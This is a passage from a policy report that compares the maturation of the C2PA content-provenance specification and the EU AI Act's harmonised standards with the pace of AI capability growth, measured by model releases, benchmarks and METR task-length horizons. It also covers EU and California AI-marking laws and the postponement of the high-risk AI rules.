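| 1.0 | December 2021 | First release | OpenAI's GLIDE made pictures of 256 by 256 pixels |
| 1.1 | September 2022 | More secure hashing for formats such as MP4 video | People could run Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on a home computer |
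| 1.2 | October 2022 | Support for unprocessed camera files | Meta and Google had shown silent video clips a few seconds long |
| 1.3 | April 2023 | More picture, sound and video formats | A fake picture of Pope Francis in a puffer coat had recently fooled many people |
| 1.4 | November 2023 | Support for e-books and office documents | Stable Video Diffusion could turn a picture into a clip of a few seconds |
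| 2.0 | January 2024 | New Trust List, and no named people in the core record | OpenAI showed minute-long clips from Sora the next month |
| 2.1 | September 2024 | Fixes for all publicly disclosed security flaws | Customers of Runway could make ten-second clips |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Better recovery of lost records | Google's Veo 3 added matching speech and sound |
| 2.3 | December 2025 | Support for live video and plain text | Sora could put a real person into almost any scene |
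| 2.4 and 2.5 | April and October 2026 | Version 2.4 includes a specific statement for disclosing AI use | Generators could make convincing video in large quantities |

By autumn 2025, fake media took little work to make. NewsGuard's *OpenAI’s Sora* reports that Sora took under five minutes to generate videos of invented fraud in Moldova's September 2025 election. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) says generators can produce photorealistic images and convincing video "at scale".

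The basic mechanism still works despite this progress, because a signature check is equally effective however realistic the fakes are. Software that detects fakes by looking for misshapen hands, by contrast, becomes useless once generators can draw hands correctly. The specification's coverage lagged behind, and support for live video came four years after version 1.0.

C2PA also did some of its most important work after publication. Version 2.0 changed whom the record identifies, and version 2.1 fixed known weaknesses. The TLS 1.3 group, by contrast, had researchers analyse its drafts before publication. New versions of C2PA also take time to reach every product. Checking software needs to support only one version and may ignore parts of a record that it doesn't recognise. Most of the well-known products that have passed C2PA's conformance tests were tested against version 2.2, although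 the latest is 2.5.

### The ISO version

C2PA has also tried to make its specification an international standard. Slides from C2PA (2024) show that it had sent a draft of version 2.1 to an ISO committee by August 2024. It used a fast-track procedure that skips the early drafting stages. ASIS&T explains that a positive vote under this procedure leads straight to publication.

ISO's *Authenticity of Information* listed the draft, ISO/DIS 22144, in the enquiry phase in January 2025. ASIS&T, an association of information professionals, reports in *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* that it voted "No" with comments. It was satisfied with the technical details but wanted ISO to check which versions of other standards the draft cited. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) expected ISO approval in 2025 or 2026. C2PA had not announced ISO publication in its news list by the end of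 July 2026.

An ISO standard based on version 2.1 would be four versions behind C2PA's own specification. It could still be useful to lawmakers, since ISO is an international standardisation body under EU law and C2PA isn't.

### Which products attach or read the record

| Year | Cameras and phones | AI generators | Platforms that read the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Leica M11-P (October) | Adobe Firefly (March), Microsoft Designer (September) | |
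| 2024 | Sony α1 and α7S III (March) | DALL-E (February), Runway (June) | Meta (February), TikTok and LinkedIn (May), YouTube (October) |
| 2025 | Samsung Galaxy, for AI edits (January), Canon EOS R1 (July), Google Pixel (September) | Google Gemini (August) | Pinterest (April) |
| 2026 | Sony α7R VI (June) | Grok Imagine (April), Claude (September), Kling (November), Mistral (December) | X (January) |

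AI generators have adopted C2PA especially quickly in recent months. At least 29 generators or AI media services attached the record by early December 2026, and 13 of them started in August or later. Some of those start dates are only when users first noticed a record, but the timing suggests that the European and Californian marking laws, which began to apply in August 2026, sped up adoption much as the liability shift did for EMV.

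By mid-2026, no dedicated camera had passed C2PA's conformance programme, and Sony and Canon used their own trust lists. Other companies' software may therefore confirm that a camera's record is valid but not trust its signer. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, a service for photographers, handled only still images in December 2026, although some Sony cameras can also sign video.

In February 2026, C2PA reported more than 6,000 members and affiliates with "live applications of Content Credentials". But by 14 May, about 11 months after its conformance programme launched, only 54 products from 31 companies had passed. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and the programme had a queue. Neither figure measures the share of pictures or videos that carry a record, so C2PA's adoption time can't be measured the way EMV's can.

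### How often platforms keep and show it

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested whether social media platforms kept a video's C2PA record. In October 2025, reporters generated a video with Sora, confirmed that its record listed OpenAI and identified the video as AI-generated, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings.

All eight platforms removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and they had to open the description to see the notice, which said "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, were all on C2PA's steering committee. A Google spokesperson said that adoption would take time, and C2PA's chair said that the industry had to keep improving its approach.

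One video can't show how often a platform fails, but a larger test the next year found a similar problem. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded AI-generated files with standard provenance signals to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the files but commonly removed the signals. That share is higher than in the earlier test, but the two tests used different files and platforms, so it is only weak evidence of improvement. A label is less useful without the underlying record, because neither someone who downloads the file nor the next platform it's uploaded to can check the label against that record.

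The record can disappear even before a platform receives the file. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that Sora's download button preserved the record, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it. Indicator found that cropping an AI-generated video, or saving it to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere, could remove the metadata that many platforms use for labels.

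Platforms may now have more reason to fix this. TikTok joined the steering committee in July 2026, according to C2PA (2026), and a California law will soon require large platforms to look for records of where media came from.

### Laws that require marking

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators of images, sound, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that AI made or altered it. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The article doesn't name C2PA or any other method. The table's dates for existing systems come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

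| Law | Applies from | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026 | Providers of new generators | Mark the output in a machine-readable form |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 December 2026 | Providers of generators on the market before 2 August 2026 | The same |
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Providers of large generators | Embed a hidden disclosure, and offer a visible one and a free detection tool |
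| California AI Transparency Act | 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data and make it available to users |
| California AI Transparency Act | 1 January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Let users include a hidden disclosure |

On 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the first deadline, the European Commission published a code of practice to help companies comply with Article 50. Independent experts wrote the code (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) stresses that it is voluntary, so it can't make any particular technique compulsory. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) still expects it to become an important reference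 point for showing compliance, but it doesn't give companies the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

California's act covers generators with more than one million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the state postponed the first duties from 1 January 2026 to match the European date. The two sets of rules are also similar in substance. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the group that wrote the European marking rules call them "aligned" with California's.

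California's rule for platforms comes closest to requiring C2PA. BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853* summarises it as a duty to detect provenance data that follows "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards-setting body. C2PA is the obvious candidate, though the summary doesn't name it. The wording allows the accepted specification to change without a new law, but platforms can't be certain which specifications and versions are widely enough adopted to count.

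The European duty applies to companies that provide generators, and most generators could already attach a record. In the tests, much of the loss happened later, on social media. California's 2027 rule is therefore better aimed at the weakest point, at least for platforms with more than two million monthly users. Both laws also had an important advantage over the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, because lawmakers could rely on a specification that companies had used for several years.

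### Criticisms and replies

The most common criticism is that the record is too easy to lose. C2PA's response is to combine it with two other techniques. A *watermark* is an invisible pattern in the picture that can point to a copy of the record in an online database. A *fingerprint* is a number calculated from the picture's pixels that software can use to search for a matching record, without adding anything to the picture. OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. Its *Advancing content provenance* acknowledges that uploads, resizing and screenshots can destroy C2PA data, and describes how the company added Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to its images.

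These additions only partly solve the problem. C2PA acknowledges that people can remove or forge some watermarks, and that fingerprint matches are only probable. A watermark is also of little use to someone who can't read it. When the Post ran its test, neither OpenAI nor Google had given the public access to its watermark detector.

Critics also point out that a missing record proves nothing. C2PA advises people to treat content without a valid record "cautiously", but a missing record can make a picture slightly more likely to be real if AI generators attach records more often than cameras do. Suppose a website has 900 real photographs and 100 AI-generated pictures, and that 5% of the photographs and 40% of the AI pictures still carry a record. That leaves 855 photographs and 60 AI pictures without one, so only 6.6% of the pictures without a record are AI-generated, compared with 10% of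 all the pictures.

One response is to use C2PA mainly to prove that real footage is real, rather than to spot fakes. The Japanese technology journalist 小寺 (2026) describes this shift in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, using Ukraine's public broadcaster as an example. The British government has begun a similar trial with some of its own content, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. This approach can work even if other pictures have no record, but viewers must be able to see the record where they find the footage. Someone can also remove the record from a genuine video and claim the video is fake.

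Privacy campaigners worry that C2PA records can reveal too much. Masnick (2026) recounts a scenario from WITNESS, a human rights group, in which a documentary filmmaker wants to send journalists footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. She uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it, and she gave her name, email address and country when she installed the software. The footage's C2PA record could identify her even though she never used AI. WITNESS generally supports transparency rules but wants better protection against such exposure.

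C2PA encourages software makers to let people choose what the record includes, and later programs can remove some statements from it. Version 2.0 took named people out of the core specification, although companies can still add identity information through a separate specification. These protections reduce the risk, but how well they work depends on the software's default settings and on whether users understand them. The filmmaker may have little choice if her distributors insist on a record.

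Attackers can also sometimes obtain a genuine signature for a false picture. In August 2025, Nikon added C2PA to its Z6III camera. Within days, someone got the camera to sign an image that combined a real photograph with a picture from elsewhere. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates. A year later, the security researcher David Buchanan showed that an attacker with full control of an Android phone could make it sign any image. Google recognised the weakness but decided not to fix it, because that would mean redesigning much of the operating system.

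## How fast AI capability changes: releases, benchmarks and task length

AI generators improved greatly while C2PA was revising its specification, but comparing that progress with a standard's drafting time requires knowing how long a capability cycle lasts. The cycle's length can be estimated from model releases, from task length, or from the time a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) takes to go from hard to largely solved. These estimates range from about two months to nearly two years.

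### New models every few months

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, o4-mini | | |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | |
| September 2025 | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | | |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | |
| By April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Mythos Preview (limited release) | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
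| By May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | |
| By September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | |
| By November 2026 | | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 |

Many of these dates come from the release list in *WeirdML Time Horizons* and the update log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A row marked "by" gives the latest possible date.

OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 in at most 13 months, with versions 5.1 to 5.6 in between, or about one new numbered version every two months. Anthropic followed Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in just under a year, or one release every two to three months, not counting the other Opus models. Google released two new versions in about the same period.

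Testers struggle to keep up. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and in May 2026 it still had no results for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

Counting releases is an imperfect way to measure the pace of change because releases differ in size. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on a test of operating a computer, up from 83.5% for Fable 5.1, and 41.3% on a test of freelance work, up from 17.9%.

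### Two benchmarks that were hard in 2025

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic subjects. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. Twenty-two months later, in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%.

Those two scores probably exaggerate the pace. Fable 5.2 had tools, while the 2025 models answered without them. The exam's makers had also filtered out questions that the best models of the time could answer (Kwa, West and colleagues, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). The score therefore started near zero by design.

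The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work because it tests AI on real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues reported a best score of 2.5% in October 2025, and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% about a year later. About half of that rise came with Fable 5.2 alone, since Anthropic's table lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. The test conditions again differed slightly, with Fable 5.2 run at "high" effort and the other models at their highest setting.

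At 41.3%, the benchmark is a long way from solved. Odds are easier to extrapolate than percentages, which can't go above 100. The odds of success on the index rose from 1:39 to about 7:10, a 27-fold increase. If the odds kept rising at the same average rate, the score would pass 74% in about five more months, roughly a year and a half after the benchmark appeared. This is a rough guess from two data points.

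### How METR measures task length

Once models get nearly everything right, a benchmark stops being useful, and the next one has a different scale. METR's answer was to measure difficulty by how long a task takes a person. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software, from choosing the right file (three seconds) to speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (eight hours) and beyond. They worked in four steps:

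1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempted most of the tasks. The geometric mean of the successful times became the task's length.
2. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and software scored the attempts.
3. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve linking task length to the chance of success. The length at which that chance is 50% is the model's *time horizon*.
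4. They plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in the third step is

P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 50%, so a model has an even chance when *t* equals *h*. Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. Taking five as the ratio, a model with a one-hour horizon would have an 80% chance on a 12-minute task and a 20% chance on a five-hour one.

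The horizon doesn't measure how long the AI works. METR says AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. That 3,300-fold increase is nearly 12 doublings in about six years, or one roughly every six months. Fitting a line through all the leading models in between gives a slightly slower pace, with the horizon doubling every 207 days.

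### From seven months to about four

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, original paper | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | |
| METR, later version including o3 | 2019 to April 2025 | 207 days | 166 to 240 days |
| METR, larger task set, as of October 2026 | Since 2023 | 129 days | 104 to 158 days |
| METR, November 2026 update | Up to GPT-6 Astra | About 3.6 months | |
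| *WeirdML Time Horizons* | June 2023 to February 2026 | 4.8 months | 3.8 to 5.8 months |
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults | Late 2023 through 2024 | About 70 days | |

The seven-month figure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The leading model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the October 2026 fit. METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and also gives the 3.6-month doubling time. That is about 110 days, which lies within the October interval, so it isn't good evidence of a further acceleration.

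In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. The record was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Starting from five hours, a doubling time of 207 days (about seven months) gives about 17 hours after a year, while 129 days (about four months) gives about 36. The reported horizon of a work week is much closer to the faster trend, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

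### How reliable the trend is

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few long tasks. Its January 2026 revision included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026).

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. An error that affects every model equally shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. At 129 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to about five months of progress.

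Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short. Metavert also reports that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. Using 2024 models, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified but 143 days on their own tasks. They suspect that SWE-bench's time estimates are too short for the easier tasks, which would widen the range of task lengths and make progress look faster. On the WeirdML tasks, the doubling time is close to METR's, but the time horizon of Opus 4.6 is 38 hours, compared with 12 on METR's tasks.

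Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in both fields, which makes it easier to train models on them. The speed-up may be weaker in other fields.

Each doubling in task length can also represent a different amount of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size.

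*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple model in which small gains in accuracy produce exponential growth in task length. Suppose a task consists of *n* independent steps and the AI fails each with probability ε. It has an even chance of finishing when (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.5, so its 50% horizon is about 0.69/ε steps. An error rate of 1% allows 69 steps, and 0.5% allows 138. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon, even though a gain of half a percentage point would hardly show up on an ordinary benchmark. The model is only approximate, since it implies that the 80% horizon is about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, while METR measured it as four to six times shorter.

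For comparison with standards, a reasonable estimate is that the length of checkable software tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. This doesn't mean AI becomes twice as good in that time.

### Benchmarks and real work

METR rejects the idea that its chart shows AI may soon replace many knowledge workers, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share it to suggest this. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike the work in most jobs. The people it times are also new to the problem. On METR's own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix faults as the code's maintainers, so a task that takes a contractor eight hours might take a maintainer 30 to 90 minutes.

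Models also do worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, although Kwa and colleagues found that they were improving on both at a similar rate. Tasks that require judgment are harder still for models. For the November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's ratings on this task had nevertheless risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

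*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections with data on tasks that OpenAI and Google employees gave to AI. Naam used Epoch AI's composite index of benchmark scores to extend METR's trend to newer models. The extended trend projects an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected between June and October.

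The gap is probably real but smaller than those multiples suggest. METR checked that people could complete its original tasks, while an employee may ask for something that can't be done. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would be possible only on very short tasks. The 50% level is less sensitive to this, and results there are better. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

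### Adoption by companies

Companies adopt AI more slowly than developers improve it. In Eurostat's surveys of EU companies with at least ten employees, the share using any AI technology rose from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, doubling about every year and a half. A company counts as a user even if only one department uses a single AI tool, so the surveys don't measure how much of its work AI does.

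Some of the delay comes from the developers. According to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic gave very few customers access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 and only later released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public. It then suspended access to Fable 5 for a time.

The AI capability cycle against which a rule should be judged therefore depends on whom the rule covers. A rule for developers has to cover the newest models, while a rule for banks or hospitals mostly applies to systems that their staff have had time to buy and install. The cycle lengths below can be compared with the time standards take to mature.

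| One cycle | Length | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New numbered release from OpenAI or Anthropic | 2 to 3 months | Releases differ greatly in size |
| New generation, GPT-5 to GPT-6 | About 13 months | Developers choose the names |
| Humanity's Last Exam, from 8% to 74% | 22 months | Only the later model had tools |
| Remote Labor Index, from 2.5% to 41% | About 12 months | AI still fails most projects |
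| Doubling of task length, since 2023 | About 4 months (104 to 158 days) | Mostly software tasks with checkable answers |
| Doubling of the share of EU companies using AI | About 18 months | Counts any use, however small |

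## The European AI Act and its unfinished standards

New AI models appear every few months, but companies have been waiting since May 2023 for most of the standards that are meant to explain the EU's rules on high-risk AI. By late October 2026, only one of those standards had legal effect, and the EU had postponed the rules by 12 to 16 months, partly because the standards were late.

### What the standards should settle

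The AI Act treats a system as high-risk in two situations. The first is when it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. The second involves products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. AI that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

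| Subject | Article | What the Act requires | Detail a standard could supply | Status on 21 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Find and reduce risks throughout the system's life | How to judge whether a remaining risk is acceptable | In development, target end of 2026 |
| Data | 10 | Use relevant, representative data and look for bias | How to measure bias | In development, target end of 2026 |
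| Logging | 12 | Make the system record events automatically | Which events, in how much detail | In development, target end of 2026 |
| Transparency | 13 | Give customers clear instructions, including the system's limits | Which results the instructions must report | In development, target end of 2026 |
| Human oversight | 14 | Let people monitor the system and stop it | How to test whether oversight works | In development, target end of 2026 |
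| Accuracy | 15 | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy | Which measures and test data to use | In development, target end of 2026 |
| Robustness | 15 | Cope with errors and unexpected inputs | Which disturbances to test | In development, target end of 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Resist attempts to manipulate the system | Which attacks to test | In development, target end of 2026 |
| Quality management | 17 | Run a documented set of company procedures | What the procedures must contain | Legal effect since 14 October 2026 |
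| Conformity assessment | 43 | Check the system before selling it | How to carry out the check | In development, target end of 2026 |

The status comes from the European Parliament's research service. The target is the one CEN and CENELEC set in October 2025 for the whole package. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and instead points their developers to a code of practice.

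Accuracy shows why standards need detail. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are qualified. A screening program shortlists 90 of the qualified applicants and 90 of the unqualified ones. It has classified 900 people correctly, so it is 90% accurate, yet half the people on its shortlist are unqualified. A program that rejected everyone would also be 90% accurate. A standard could specify which figures providers should report, and for which groups of applicants. Setting a limit on how many qualified applicants a program may reject would be harder.

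### Selling a system without a standard

A provider can meet the duties without a standard, but it has to work out what the duties require and defend its interpretation. The company behind the screening program could choose its own measures, write down its reasons and declare that the program complies. An authority might later disagree, and the company would have no presumption of conformity to rely on.

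Most providers of Annex III systems can assess their own products whether or not a standard exists. Under Article 43, however, providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself. Otherwise they need an outside assessor.

Some manufacturers of Annex I products face a similar condition. Certain product laws let them skip the outside assessor if they follow harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, allows this for high-risk products only if harmonised standards or common specifications also cover all the Act's technical requirements for the AI system. The one finished standard doesn't help these manufacturers because it covers quality management, which is a duty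 of the company and not a requirement for the system. The regulation also acknowledges delays in setting up the national arrangements for assessment, so the outside assessors may not be ready either.

### Three years and five months to the first standard

CEN and CENELEC created a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent them its standardisation request nearly two years later. The first resulting standard is EN 18286, on quality management.

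| Date | Event | Months since the request | Months since the previous event |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards | 0 | |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline | 23 | 23 |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates the request | 25 | 2 |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline | 27 | 2 |
| 14–16 October 2025 | They adopt measures to speed up the work | 29 | 2 |
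| 30 October 2025 | EN 18286 goes out for public enquiry | 29 | Half a month |
| 11 June 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve it | 37 | 7 |
| July 2026 | They publish it | 38 | 1 |
| 14 October 2026 | It gains legal effect through the Official Journal | 41 | 3 |

The exact enquiry date comes from Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. It fits the announcement by CEN and CENELEC that month that the enquiry would open within weeks. The approval date comes from CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard, and CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) confirms the month. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, gives the date of legal effect. (The Parliament's research service dates publication to October, apparently because the reference appeared in the Official Journal then.)

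EN 18286 took three years and five months to go from the request to legal recognition. Counted from the public enquiry, it took 349 days.

The standard was late, but it wasn't slow compared with other standards. It took about 38 months from request to publication, the same as the IETF's median for 2020 and a little over half the six years that the Commission gives as the European average. The original deadline allowed only 23 months. Other committees' records were enough to predict in 2023 that CEN and CENELEC would probably miss it.

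EN 18286 is also the quickest of the set, so its record makes the committee look faster than it is. By December 2026, the request was 43 months old, and most of the work it covers had not yet produced a standard. Here again there is a censoring problem, because counting only finished standards leaves out the slower ones.

The order in which the standards appear matters as much as the timing. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes EN 18286 as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Such procedures should remain useful through many model releases, but a company can follow all of them and still not know how accurate its system must be or which attacks it must withstand.

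### How the EU moved the dates

Under the original Act, the duties for Annex III systems would have started on 2 August 2026, weeks after EN 18286 came out and more than two months before that standard had legal effect. The Commission had planned for a longer gap, and companies would have had about 15 months to apply the standards if CEN and CENELEC had met the April 2025 deadline.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties.

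| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The regulation that made this change records the Parliament's vote on 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision on 29 June, so the adoption date given by the Parliament's research service, 29 May, can't be right. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun.

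The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay: standards and other guidance were late, and the national authorities that would enforce the rules had not been set up on time. Finishing the standards on schedule would have solved only part of the problem.

The postponement also exempts more systems. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. A company that sells the first unit of a screening program in November 2027 can keep selling the same program for years without complying. The main exception is systems intended for use by public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption may not last long for a product that changes with every new model. It is more useful to the maker of a specialised system that rarely changes, and such a system may also most need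 checking if nobody has updated it for years.

Lawmakers moved faster where they didn't depend on a standard. The same regulation bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the ban applied from 2 December 2026, just over four months after the regulation took effect. A general-purpose image generator escapes the ban if it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent such images. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The regulation sets no numerical threshold, which leaves some technical judgment to companies.

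### Fixed dates instead of a trigger

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November, would have tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. Once the Commission confirmed that enough support was available, the duties would have begun six months later for Annex III systems and 12 months later for Annex I products. If the confirmation came late or never, they would have begun on the dates that are now in the law.

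Three invented cases show the difference.

| When the Commission confirms that support is ready | Annex III duties begin under the proposal | Annex I duties begin under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Never | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the final law, the duties begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 in all three cases. The proposal could therefore have brought the duties forward but not delayed them beyond those dates. People affected by high-risk AI would have gained protection sooner if the committee finished early, but companies could have had as little as six months' notice.

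The trigger would also have given some committee members a reason to stall. A company that expected the rules to be expensive could have slowed the committee down and so delayed its own duties by several months. With fixed dates, it gains nothing by stalling unless lawmakers postpone the rules again.

A company that has seen one postponement may reasonably wonder whether to prepare for December 2027 at all. The card networks' liability shift worked in the United States partly because shops could already buy chip terminals when it took effect. The EU has set its deadline before most of the equivalent tools for compliance, such as technical standards, are available.

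### How much time is left

The timetable is tight even if the committee works as quickly as it did on EN 18286, which took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to legal effect. At that pace, a standard would have to enter its enquiry by 18 December 2026 to have legal effect on 2 December 2027. A standard for Annex I products would have to enter its enquiry by 19 August 2027.

Companies also need time to apply a finished standard. *European AI Standards*, a 2025 paper by Robert Kilian and two co-authors, draws on interviews with 23 organisations. It concludes that a company needs at least 12 months to put one standard into practice, and that smaller companies struggle to take part in writing standards. EN 18286 allows slightly more than 12 months, because it gained legal effect about thirteen and a half months before the Annex III duties begin. A standard published on the last day of 2026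 would leave only 11 months, or about eight if companies waited until it was cited in the Official Journal. They don't have to wait, and some will start from the drafts, as Wi-Fi manufacturers do.

Interviews with 23 organisations are a good way to find problems but a poor way to measure how common they are. If one company in ten faces a particular obstacle, there is a 91% chance that at least one of 23 companies picked at random will face it. But if 12 of the 23 reported an obstacle, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to about 70%. The real uncertainty is larger, since organisations that agree to an interview about the AI Act probably aren't typical. Companies that will bear the cost of a rule also have an interest in saying they need more time, though they may be right.

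### Why the standards were late

The simplest explanation for why CEN and CENELEC missed the deadlines is that they started late and had too little time. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 but didn't request standards until 2023, and the Act became law only in 2024, so for the first year or so the committee was writing standards for a law whose text could still change. In June 2025, two months after the original deadline, the Commission updated the request to match the final law and allowed about two more months. The late start and short deadlines don't explain why most of the standards were still unfinished more than a year after the second deadline.

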